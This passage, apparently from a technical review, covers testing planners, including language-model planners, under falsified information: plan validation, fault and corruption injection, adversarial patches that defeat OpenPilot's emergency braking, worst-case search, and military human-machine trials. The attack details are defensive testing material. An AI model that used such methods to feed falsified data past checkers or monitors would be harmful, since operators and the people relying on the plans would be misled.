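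A system for restoring electricity after a fault, in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), has a fallback for such cases. Language models propose and choose plans. If a model returns nothing, breaks the required format or proposes an action that is not on the list of candidates, an ordinary program takes over. To choose among plans, it gives each plan $p$ the score

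$$S(p) = \lambda_1 L(p) + \lambda_2 N(p) - \lambda_3 V(p) - \lambda_4 I(p),$$

where $L$ is the restored load, weighted by importance, $N$ the number of critical users reconnected, $V$ the number of voltage violations and $I$ the number of overloaded lines. Operators set the weights $\lambda$.

This fallback runs when the output is faulty, so a well-formed plan based on a false grid record would not trigger it. A false record can also make the score wrong. If the record lists a broken line as working, a plan that uses the line gets credit for reconnecting a hospital that will remain without power.

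The convoy's checker has the same weakness. If a model proposes driving to the junction and taking the bridge, and the bridge is reported intact, the checker finds every precondition satisfied and approves the plan. If the report is false 20% of the time, the approved plan fails 20% of the time, however thorough the checker is. Xia's power-grid gate failed in the same way when it relied on the same falsified data as the program making the requests. A false report can also make the checker reject a good plan.

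The checker therefore needs evidence from sources the proposing model does not use. AKR, which treats its planner as untrusted, gets this evidence from its own observations. When no such evidence is available, the checker can at least test the fallback in a different state. For example, if the reports on the bridge and the river came through one channel, the checker can mark both as impassable. A fallback by the ford then fails the check, and one by the highway passes.

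### New plans, and old assumptions in new words

The main argument for language models is that they can compose responses nobody wrote in advance. In Huang and colleagues' lunar tests, AKR, usually with a language model as its planner, completed nearly all the runs that included unexpected problems. The original written procedures could not handle those problems. Language models can also use information that a formal model does not represent. A message that "the dam upstream is releasing water" gives no value for either crossing, but a language model could infer from it that both are at risk. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining this ability to handle ordinary language and incomplete descriptions with the guarantees of classical planners.

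Apart from the lack of a guarantee, the main argument against using these models to propose fallback plans is that the plans may all fail for the same reason. Asked for three alternatives, a model might suggest crossing the bridge in a single column, crossing one truck at a time, or unloading the trucks and carrying the supplies across. All three need the bridge to be standing, so one false report about it can make them all fail.

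A program could detect this problem by comparing the preconditions of the three plans and the source of each fact. But plans in ordinary language do not list their preconditions, so somebody must first translate them into formal actions. If a language model does the translation, it may leave out the same assumption it overlooked when writing the plans.

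## Checking fallback plans by proof and by simulation

A program can check a plan written as formal actions before anyone relies on it. If the program works through every case that the model allows, the result is a proof, though its reliability depends on how accurate the model is. Simulation can include faults that the model leaves out, such as a sensor that freezes, but it tests only the cases that someone runs.

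### Running every branch through the model

Plan validators such as VAL, which *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) also uses, check each action's preconditions in turn and then the goal. For problems with only true-or-false facts this is quick because, as *PDDL2.1* (2011) points out, a plan is finite and the validator can simply simulate it. (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning problems.)

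This procedure follows one sequence of actions from one starting state. To check a contingent plan, the program must carry along the whole set of states that are still possible:

1. Before each action, it confirms that the preconditions hold in every state in the set.
2. At each observation, it divides the set by result and confirms that the plan has a branch for every result that could occur.
3. At the end of each branch, it confirms that every remaining state meets the goal or is a safe hold, and that the branch is on time.

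The convoy's set of possible states starts with four, since the bridge may be intact or down and the river low or high. Inspecting the bridge leaves two states in each branch. If the bridge is down, the river may still be low or high, so a plan that takes the ford without first inspecting the river fails the check at the fording action. A plan that inspects the river but has no branch for high water fails at the observation. The full contingent plan passes, and the convoy arrives at hour 9 on its slowest branch.

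That is exactly the deadline, so the result depends on rounding. *PDDL2.1* accepts that validators can evaluate numerical conditions only to within a tolerance. With a tolerance of one minute, a validator might also pass a branch that arrives a minute late.

The choice of starting states matters more. If the checker starts only from the reported state, with the bridge intact and the river low, it follows only the first branch, and the plan would pass whatever mistakes the fallbacks contained. The checker also needs to test each fallback from every moment at which it can begin. For example, the return to base passes if the convoy leaves the junction at hour 2 but fails if it leaves at hour 2.25.

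If a checker accepts a safe hold as a valid ending, a plan to stay at the base forever would pass without reaching the goal. The checker should therefore list which branches reach the goal and which end in a safe hold.

Validators can be wrong too. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, note that ambiguities in planning languages have led to different interpretations of plan correctness. They wrote an exact definition for the part of PDDL2.1 that deals with time, and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their validator follows it. The proof rules out mismatches between the validator and the definition, but the validator can still accept a plan based on a false description of the starting state.

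### Plans that may repeat an action

A policy for a problem with uncertain outcomes may return to a state it has already visited, so the checker can't simply follow it to the end. Both strong and strong cyclic policies must be closed. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) defines a policy as closed if every run leads either to the goal or to a state for which the policy has an action. A strong policy also never visits a state twice, while a strong cyclic policy must have a path to the goal from every state it can reach.

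To test a policy, a program searches forward from the start and lists every state the policy can reach. If any non-goal state on the list has no action, the policy isn't closed. The program then works backwards from the goal and marks the states that can still reach it. Any unmarked state is a trap. The policy is strong if it passes both tests and the listed states contain no loop.

In an example from *Policy-Space Search* (2024), an action in state D leads either to the goal or to state E, and an action in E leads back to D. A policy with these two actions is strong cyclic. The policy could loop forever, but the proof assumes fairness, meaning that the action in D will not lead to E every time.

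Fairness is a poor assumption when information may be compromised. Suppose a fallback plan requires the convoy to repeat a radio request until headquarters answers. The checker accepts this plan as strong cyclic, but someone jamming the channel can make every request fail. The checker should require a strong policy or a limit on the number of attempts wherever an opponent or a permanent fault could decide the outcome.

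These checks can also be slow for a short plan. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) proves that a policy with $2m$ controller states can reach a number of system states exponential in $m$.

### Failure probabilities and wrong sensor models

Probabilistic model checking is the formal verification of systems with random behaviour, according to the overview *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). It can also cover quantities such as power consumption. For the convoy's plan with an uninspected ford and independent errors, it would calculate the 6% chance of failure and the mean time of 2.9 hours directly from the model, without the sampling error of a simulation.

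The user has to specify what the plan can observe. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), on the model checker Storm, explains that the standard analysis considers all policies, including ones that depend on the exact state. A convoy that knew the exact state before leaving the base would take 2 hours by the bridge, 4 by the ford or 6 by the highway, for a mean of 2.52 hours. Using only what the convoy can observe, the best plan that is certain to arrive takes a mean of 3.24 hours, so the standard analysis would give a figure that the convoy cannot achieve.

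The probabilities in the model may also be wrong. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from a finished policy and a minimum acceptable value, and find how far the true observation probabilities can depart from the model before the policy falls below that value. Allowing a larger departure $\delta$ never improves the worst case, so the program can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of $\delta$. In a simple version of this calculation, the convoy stays within its 5% cap on failure as long as the inspection repeats a false report no more than 25% of the time.

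Kraske and colleagues solve the problem for errors that stay fixed throughout a run and for errors that can depend on everything that has happened so far. History-dependent errors give an opponent more freedom, but the program needs only polynomial time for them, compared with up to exponential time for fixed errors. It is faster because it can let the error depend on the policy's current memory state instead of the full history. Fixed errors are a special case of history-dependent errors, so a departure that is tolerable in the history-dependent version is also tolerable in the fixed version.

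Their programs handled problems with tens of thousands of states. The guarantees hold only if the policy's value is calculated exactly, but the programs used close approximations. The policies also have no instruction for an observation that the original model rules out, which a falsified sensor might well produce.

### How many cases there are

Suppose a planner receives 20 true-or-false variables and at most $k$ of them are false. The number of cases to check, including the one with no errors, is

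$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{20}{i}.$$

If a value can also be missing, each affected variable has two possible faults instead of one, which multiplies each term by $2^i$:

| Most variables affected | Wrong values only | Wrong or missing values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 801 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 9,921 |
| no limit | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |

If each of at most two wrong values can start at any of ten steps, the number of cases rises from 211 to 19,201. All these figures are for a single true state.

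Many of the cases are equivalent for a fixed plan. If the plan, its fallbacks and their triggers use only six of the 20 variables, $2^6 = 64$ cases cover every combination of wrong values that matters. This shortcut doesn't work for a system that replans, since a variable that the current plan doesn't use may change the next plan.

A limit of two or three wrong values makes sense only if errors are independent. Suppose the 20 variables arrive over four channels, five on each. An attacker who controls one channel can falsify five values together, which is not covered by the 211 cases with up to two wrong values or the 1,351 with up to three. Checking every combination of false values on any one channel takes only $1 + 4 \times 31 = 125$ cases and is probably a better use of time.

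### Whether a fallback depends on the same source

A checker can find shared dependencies by working backwards through each plan to the facts it needs at the start, then tracing each fact to its source. Suppose the bridge and river reports came in the same radio message, and a road authority publishes the state of the highway:

| Plan | Fact it needs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | bridge intact | radio message |
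| Ford | river low | radio message |
| Highway | highway open | road authority |

The bridge and ford plans have no fact in common, so a checker that compares only facts would accept the ford as an independent fallback. Comparing sources shows that both plans depend on the same radio message. The checker should also trace where each source gets its information, since the road authority might rely on the same flood gauges as the radio message. It should trace the sources for the trigger too. If the convoy switches plans only when a camera shows the bridge down, and that camera also supplied the original report, a false picture prevents the switch to any fallback.

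Some overlap is unavoidable because every route relies on the convoy's fuel gauge. If every fallback fails when all facts from one source take their worst values, that source alone can make the entire plan fail.

Some planners, such as language models, have no list of preconditions. *StateWise* tests whether their decisions depend on a stored record by changing or removing that record, keeping everything else the same and having the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record was critical to the decision. An agent whose answers vary between runs needs several comparisons. On 150 coding tasks with corrupted records, an agent that found critical records this way, then verified and repaired them, was correct in 93.3% of cases, compared with 38.7% for the agent alone. The improvement comes from the whole procedure, which includes asking the developer about intentions that aren't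 written down in any file.

Changing one record at a time can miss a dependency. If two records list a bridge as intact, removing either one may leave the plan unchanged, even though the plan fails if both are false. The test should therefore also change all records from one source together.

### Falsifying information on purpose

In corruption injection, a tester falsifies chosen variables during a simulated run. The simulator must keep the true state separate from the perceived state, as the fleet simulation by Francos and colleagues does. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) specifies each injected fault by its target variable, error size, start condition and duration.

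Testers should first falsify one variable at a time, to see the effect of each, and then falsify together the variables that a common cause could corrupt. The result can also depend on when the error begins. A false river report has no effect while the convoy is crossing an intact bridge, but could send the convoy into deep water if it comes just after the convoy finds the bridge down.

A planner may receive a different fault from the one the tester requested. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated robot arm with position data that were supposed to be 0.56, 1.02 or 1.5 seconds old. The simulator had stored only 0.5 seconds of history, so the delay was 0.5 seconds at all three settings. Joy checked the actual delay and reports the discrepancy. Without that check, the results would have looked like evidence that longer delays do no extra harm.

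A fault planned for a trial may never occur. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, attaches two of its faults to tools that the task's known solution requires. Agents sometimes took another route, so these faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. If a fault occurs in 71% of trials and the agent fails in half of those, counting all trials gives a failure rate of about 36% instead of 50%.

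This problem affects a much larger test in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025), which ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a road with traffic. About half of them allowed one of six kinds of false perception, such as missed vehicles, vehicles that did not exist or delayed data. The odds of a collision in these runs were 3.09 times those in the baseline runs, about 1% of which ended in a collision. Missed vehicles had the largest effect, at 5.20 times the baseline.

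These ratios probably understate the harm. For faults meant to last a whole run, a random draw at the start determined whether the program injected anything, with one of five probabilities between 1% and 50%. If the five probabilities were used equally often, about 82% of those runs contained no false perception but were still counted as runs with injection.

### What to measure

The share of runs that reach the goal is not enough, because a planner could achieve a high share by taking risks or by always using the slowest route. Five measures cover most of what matters for a fallback:

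| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Goals reached | share of runs that reach the goal in time |
| Harmful actions | share of runs with at least one action that does damage in the true state |
| Extra cost | cost of the run minus the cost for a planner that knows the true state |
| Needless switches | share of runs that switch to a fallback although the primary plan would have worked |
| Time to switch | time from the start of the falsification to the switch |

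Measuring how much longer a plan takes than the best informed plan separates the effect of false information from the difficulty of the task. The convoy's contingent plan takes half an hour longer if the bridge is intact, an hour longer if only the ford is usable, and 3 hours longer if both crossings are closed. With independent errors, its extra time averages 0.72 hours. The highway plan never fails either, but its extra time averages 3.48 hours.

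To measure extra cost or needless switches, the tester has to run the same simulated world more than once, with the same random events. Joy did this with a language model and a scripted planner that read the true positions of the objects. When the faults affected the robot's body or its position data, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs, so the language model did not cause the failures. However, the position data were wrong by only 2.5 cm, which the gripper could tolerate.

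In another 15 runs, Joy corrupted the text of the plan. The scripted planner succeeded every time and the language model never did. But the scripted planner doesn't write its plan as text, so the corruption couldn't affect it, and the comparison doesn't show which planner handles corruption better.

If no informed planner is available, easier versions of a case can help show whether a failure is the planner's fault. *Gimitest* (2026) counts it as a bug when a learned policy solves a case but fails an easier one, and found over 100 such bugs in a policy for balancing a pole on a cart. Similarly, if a planner gets the convoy to the hospital when both reports are false but fails when one of them is corrected, the planner is at fault.

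A run that never switches to the fallback can't be included in the average time to switch, so a detector that misses most attacks but catches a few quickly would seem fast. Testers should report both the average and the share of runs that switched before the fallback expired.

### An emergency brake that reads false distances

The test by Chen and colleagues is the closest published example of testing a prepared fallback with deliberately corrupted data. They used OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The fallback was automatic emergency braking.

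In each simulation, the car travelled at 50 mph towards slower traffic. The six scenarios included the car ahead braking suddenly and another car cutting in. Without any attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, ten of them in the sudden-braking scenario.

Chen and colleagues then injected the effects of printed patches that fool the camera. One attack made the car ahead seem farther away than it was, by 10 m when it was less than 80 m away, 15 m below 25 m and 38 m below 20 m. Another changed the curvature of the planned path by 3% when the car drove over a patch on the road, and a third combined the two. They ran each attack 120 times, ten for each combination of scenario and starting distance. With no safety mechanism, every run ended in an accident.

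The emergency brake divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. At 50 mph, it starts braking when the result is below 5.9 seconds and brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. If a car at 30 mph cuts in 19 m ahead, the true time to collision is 2.1 seconds, so the brake should act at full force. With 38 m added to the distance, the brake calculates 6.4 seconds and does nothing.

This table gives the share of accidents that each set of mechanisms prevented:

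| Safety mechanisms | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Simulated driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Simulated driver and limits on control commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and brake with an independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

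The brake was the same in the first two rows, so the difference under false distances is due to the source of its data. An independent sensor helped little when only the curvature was false, since braking is not designed to keep a car in its lane. Braking did prevent some of those accidents by stopping the car before it left the road.

A combination of mechanisms can do worse than one alone. When both values were false, the simulated driver prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver, command limits and brake together prevented only 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the brake overriding the driver, but their figures suggest that the command limits mattered more. Adding the limits reduced prevention to 38%, and adding the brake then raised it to 52%.

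An average mitigation time can mislead. In the same results, the average was 3.46 seconds for the brake with false data and 3.26 seconds for the brake with the independent sensor, but the brake with false data engaged in only 19% of runs, while the one with the independent sensor engaged in every run.

Chen and colleagues injected errors directly into the output of the perception software, and they note that only some real patches cause such errors. The percentages therefore apply only after an attack has succeeded. The simulated driver follows fixed rules, so these runs cannot replace trials with people.

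### What a run of trials without failures supports

Suppose a planner has no failures in $N$ independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 21,000 trials in which AKR executed no hazardous action therefore support a rate below about 1 in 7,000. This bound applies only to the tested conditions, which included correct observations, and to the average rate across 21 combinations of planner faults and record errors. Each combination had 1,000 trials, so the bound for any one of them is about 1 in 333. For Huang and colleagues' 58 full-system runs, the bound is about 5%.

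A single failure in $N$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/N$. If engineers then repair the planner, they must restart the count because the repaired planner is a new one. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. The emergency brake with the independent sensor prevented all 120 accidents under false distances, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% on its failure rate if the runs were independent. But the runs covered 12 situations, each repeated ten times. If the repeats were nearly identical, the effective sample size was closer to 12 and the bound is about 22%.

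None of these bounds holds against an opponent who chooses the false values. Suppose a planner with 20 variables fails for exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations of false values. A random test of 21,000 combinations has about a 98% chance of missing it. If it does, the bound of 1 in 7,000 is still correct for random errors, but an attacker who knows the combination can make the planner fail every time.

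### Searching for the worst case

Testers can look for such combinations deliberately. The review *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes methods of searching for disturbances that make a system fail. One group of methods treats the disturbances as controls and uses motion-planning algorithms to "steer" the system towards failure, building a tree of possible trajectories. The tester must first describe the disturbances with a limited set of numbers, and the search can't find an attack outside that description.

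Another option is to train an opponent to produce the errors. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) warns that vehicles trained with random faults may learn to handle minor ones but remain vulnerable to critical ones. Its trained opponent chooses the size of each error, but the vehicle that receives the error and the neighbour it concerns are selected at random, whereas a real attacker would probably choose those too.

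The opponent should also be able to remember past events. According to *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), most earlier work on falsified observations assumes that the opponent looks only at the current state. The paper gives an algorithm for opponents and agents that use the whole history. Memory matters when a fallback has a deadline, because an opponent can build trust with accurate reports and then falsify the one the convoy relies on just before hour 2.

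A search that finds no failure doesn't support a bound of $3/N$, because its trials are not a random sample. It shows only that this search found no failure with this amount of computing. For a fixed plan with few relevant variables, it is better to run every case. The convoy has four cases, and one compromised channel out of four gives 125.

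## Testing planners with the people who will rely on them

A fallback plan can pass every check and still fail because nobody starts it in time. Suppose the convoy can't inspect the bridge and relies on its commander's judgement. The commander has to see that the plan depends on the bridge report, notice that the report is doubtful, and turn back from the junction by hour 2. If commanders complete these steps 90%, 80% and 90% of the time respectively, they use the fallback in about 65% of the cases that call for it. If the bridge is down 20% of the time, the journey fails about 7% of the time, even if the fallback always works when used.

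A display can make the first step easier by listing what each route depends on:

| Route | Depends on | Source | Age of report | Leave the junction by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | bridge intact | radio message | 6 h | hour 8 |
| Ford | river low | same radio message | 6 h | hour 6 |
| Highway | highway open | road authority | 1 h | hour 2 |

The last column shows the commander that the highway, the only route with a separate source, is the first to expire. But a display can list only the assumptions that a person or program has identified, and the language models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested met only 42% of the requirements about assumptions. Even a complete table helps only if people read it correctly under pressure, and finding out whether they do requires a trial with people.

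### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force tests planning software with military crews in a series of short trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For the third, in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools that propose courses of action, which are sequences of actions meant to achieve the commander's goal. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship.

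In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account of DASH-3, Henley reports that the tools produced options in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. The account does not give the other tools' ratings, so the comparison is between the best tool and people in general. It also does not give the number of options behind either percentage.

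Col. John Ohlund, who leads the programme behind the trials, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers gave the crews one hour to solve problems deliberately chosen from outside their normal training. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of documents, and the people often forgot or misremembered details. The company with the best tool had already put all its data into a consistent form, reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written material for its software. War on the Rocks points out that the sprint lasted only two weeks. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

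Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions a condition in which information about the situation was false. The closest case was the weather. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. They were telling the crews about a change, not leaving a false report for them to detect. Preparing the data may even have made false information less likely to be noticed. If two spreadsheets give different ranges for the same missile, the mismatch warns of an error, and tidying the data in advance may remove that warning.

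Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model invents. That is encouraging, but a tool that doesn't hallucinate can still give false outputs by accurately repeating a false report.

Even with correct data, the crew still has some checking to do when options are rated 97%. If a tool offers ten options, each with an independent 97% chance of being viable, there is a 26% chance that at least one is not.

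The earlier trials reported much less of an advantage in accuracy:

| Trial | Speed and number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | errors on a par with people's |
| DASH-2 | recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options | on a par with people's |
| DASH-3 | options in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

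The three tasks were different, so the table does not show a trend. In DASH-1, the software worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). In DASH-2, it matched weapons to targets.

A tool that is as accurate as people but much faster also produces wrong options much faster. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were 70% valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes to check them.

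The errors were also hard to spot. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that not all the options were viable and described mistakes such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 trial in which the Air Force linked several tools. One program identified objects of interest, a second matched them with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. An air battle manager said his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Analysis was still under way, and the article gives no figure for how many of the courses of action were viable. Linking the tools makes it more important to test them with false inputs, because an error in the first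 program's output carries through to the other two.

The most recent DASH experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew and collected data on workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A lower workload could give the crew time to question a plan, but it could also result from the crew no longer questioning plans. To tell which, the Air Force would need runs in which the crew should reject the plan.

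### The Army's COA-GPT

COA-GPT is an experimental US Army system that uses generative AI to draft courses of action. In the version that *COA-GPT* (2024) describes, reviewers see each plan as a graphic with a short summary, and the system revises the plan in response to their written comments. Once they approve a plan, the system simulates it several times and collects measurements.

To compare plans fairly, the researchers used the same two pieces of feedback every time. In the first, they told the system to have both friendly aviation units engage the enemy's aviation units. In the second, they told it to assign a scout unit to a particular bridge and send the other ground forces towards the enemy artillery in two groups. This tests whether the system follows corrections, but not whether a reviewer would have noticed that the plan needed them.

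The system was part of the U.S. Army's Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The Army says the aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Leaders could direct the software by drawing on a shared map, which the Army hopes will reduce miscommunication and mental effort. The Army's announcement includes no measurements of plan quality, speed or errors, so the trial is evidence of little more than soldiers using the system in a large exercise.

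The map is meant to convey the commander's intent to the software. A fallback also needs the software to show the commander which facts the plan relies on and how old they are.

### When people correct a planner

A smaller study gives better evidence on what people can add to a plan. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) gave 24 people six tasks in which drones had to photograph unidentified vessels, visit friendly sites and sometimes deliver supplies. For each task, participants received a plan from an automated planner and then an intelligence update with information the planner could not represent, such as fog over two squares of the map.

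Participants wrote a better plan by hand and also described, in ordinary language, what they would tell the planner. Singh and colleagues translated these instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or before something else. The planner then made a new plan intended to satisfy the instructions. Its model of the world stayed unchanged, which matters because operators would probably make mistakes if they had to rewrite the model under time pressure.

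To score the plans, Singh and colleagues used a second model that included the new information. It gave 20 points for each goal, 10 for each preferred ordering of goals that the plan respected, and −1 for each action, and it averaged the total over the uncertain outcomes. The last column here is the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved, calculated from the published scores:

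| Update | Original plan | With people's instructions | Best possible | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in one area | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 81% |
| One target friendly, one armed with missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 26% |
| One drone slowed by headwinds | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 61% |
| One drone out of service, one target friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 86% |
| Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 34% |
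| Location of supplies uncertain | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 69% |

The average score rose on all six tasks, by about 10% overall. On the fourth task, most participants' instructions led to an optimal plan, but on the other five the average remained significantly below the best possible score. People gained least where they had to weigh the risk of losing drones to missiles or running out of fuel, though with only six tasks this may be a coincidence. Participants didn't know how the scoring model weighted goals against risks, so they could not have calculated the best plan.

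Only 9 of the 144 responses failed to improve the plan, and one made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the intelligence update. If the update had been false, a participant who understood it could also have made the plan worse, because the planner could not check the information people gave it.

Participants increasingly stated what the plan should achieve instead of giving step-by-step commands. This sometimes helped, as in the fog task, where many people's own plans sent a drone on an unnecessarily long route and the planner found a shorter one that still avoided the fog. But goals left the planner more freedom, and the resulting plans differed more from what participants had in mind. Singh and colleagues warn that such differences could reduce trust. In the missile task, people's handwritten plans scored 73.8, better than the planner's 70.7. Singh and colleagues believe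 participants would have corrected their instructions if they had seen the planner's plans.

The extra instructions also increased the planner's average time from 0.57 seconds to 55 seconds. In the headwind task the average was 318 seconds, excluding the researchers' work on the translation, which took about half an hour for each participant's six tasks. A drone with two minutes to turn back can't use a new plan that takes five, so a fallback would have to be ready before the update came in.

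Later military trials have begun to address some of these limits. The Army's map interface lets people express their intent directly, without a researcher translating it, and the Air Force has operators and developers improve tools together during a trial. These trials add evidence about speed and, in the DASH series, about the share of valid options, but their published results do not report how often people found and corrected a mistaken assumption in a plan. Singh and colleagues measure this only partly, because every participant received a correct update and knew that something had changed.

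### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system when one's own information would support a better decision. A person may follow wrong advice, such as driving the convoy onto the bridge because the planner recommends it, although a local driver has just said the bridge is down. A person may also miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, such as never asking about the bridge because the screen shows no warning.

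War on the Rocks argues that military staffs are at risk of deferring to planning software because officers will see polished recommendations that they did not produce and can't easily check. It cites research by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita on how little protection a "human in the loop" gives when an interface encourages users to defer. An adversary could exploit this deference without attacking the software, by feeding it decoys and spoofed signals. A headquarters with too few analysts might then process the false information quickly without detecting it.

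This argument concerns how crews could be deceived and includes no estimate of how often they would be. The DASH-3 account reports that crews' trust in the tools increased during the trial. One officer, who had been sceptical, described some outputs as "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her judgement may well have been right for the data the crews received. But crews that have seen only correct data have had no chance to learn what the tools' mistakes look like when the data are false.

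A trial with only true information can even favour the wrong crew. Suppose a planner's recommendations are right 97% of the time when its data are true, and always wrong when its data are false. One crew accepts everything. Another rejects 80% of wrong recommendations but also 10% of right ones:

| Crew | Right decisions, true data | Right decisions, false data |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 97% | 0% |
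| Checks | about 90% | 80% |

The crew that never checks does better when the data is true. If all mistakes count equally, the crew that checks does better overall when more than about 8% of cases involve false data. That threshold is lower if acting on a false report does more harm than rejecting a good plan.

### A false attack warning in 1979

Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how American air-defence aircraft took off on 9 November 1979 in response to a false warning of a missile attack. A recorded attack scenario had gone out by mistake beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command. According to a US diplomatic account from the time, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the aircraft, which carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its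 alert status.

The response resembled AKR's rule for reversible and irreversible actions. The aircraft could take off on an unverified warning because they could turn back, while the nuclear forces waited. The checks finished before anyone had to make an irreversible decision.

Recalling aircraft does not undo everything, because the other side may have seen them leave. In 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack, though the extent of that fear was uncertain. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on how an opponent reacts to it.

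A check can expose an exercise recording only if it uses information from outside the recording. Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of how AI tools could make this harder. One assistant summarizes a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three documents that agree, all based on one invented event. Asking the officer to approve the response would not help unless the officer also checked whether the strike had happened.

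### A test in six parts

Before anyone relies on a planner, testers can compare people alone, the planner alone, and people with the planner, testing each with both true and falsified information. As published, the first three DASH trials cover all three arrangements, but only with true information.

Suppose such a test gave these shares of successful missions:

| Who decides | True information | Falsified information |
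|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80% | 60% |
| Planner alone | 97% | 10% |
| People with the planner | 95% | 35% |

With true information, the planner raises people's success rate by 15 percentage points. With falsified information, people with the planner succeed 35% of the time and the planner alone 10%, so people are catching some of its errors. But they do 25 points worse than people who never saw its advice. Testers could not have found this without the runs in which people work alone on falsified information, because they would have seen only the improvement from 10% to 35%.

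If all failures count equally, this planner is worth using as long as fewer than 37.5% of missions involve false information. If failures caused by false information are ten times as harmful as others, the limit falls to about 6%. Once the crew relied on the planner, an attacker could supply false information often enough to exceed either limit.

The share of successful missions doesn't reveal why crews fail, so testers need some further measures:

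| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correct rejection | of the recommendations that would fail in the true state, the share that people reject |
| Needless rejection | of the recommendations that would work, the share that people reject |
| Correct switching | of the runs that need a fallback, the share in which people start one that works before it expires |

A commander who doubts the radio message and refuses to take the bridge is right to do so. If the commander then chooses the ford because the same message lists the river as low, that choice may still be wrong. A commander who returns to the base at hour 2.5 has chosen the right fallback too late. Testers should also ask the crew which fact they doubted, immediately after each decision. Otherwise a crew that simply dislikes bridges would seem good at detecting false bridge reports.

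Testers should start with corruption injection on the planner alone, which needs no crews and shows which false values change its recommendation. They can then use those values in the trials with people. People must get the same reports in every arrangement, or the comparison will measure the quality of the reports. They also need a realistic way to detect the error, such as a second source they could consult. If nothing available to the crew contradicts the false report, accepting it is bad luck and provides little evidence about automation bias.

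In DASH-1, crews worked first without the tools and then with them, on similar but not identical problems, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. In a better design, half the crews would start with the planner and half without it, and no crew would know in advance which runs contained false information.

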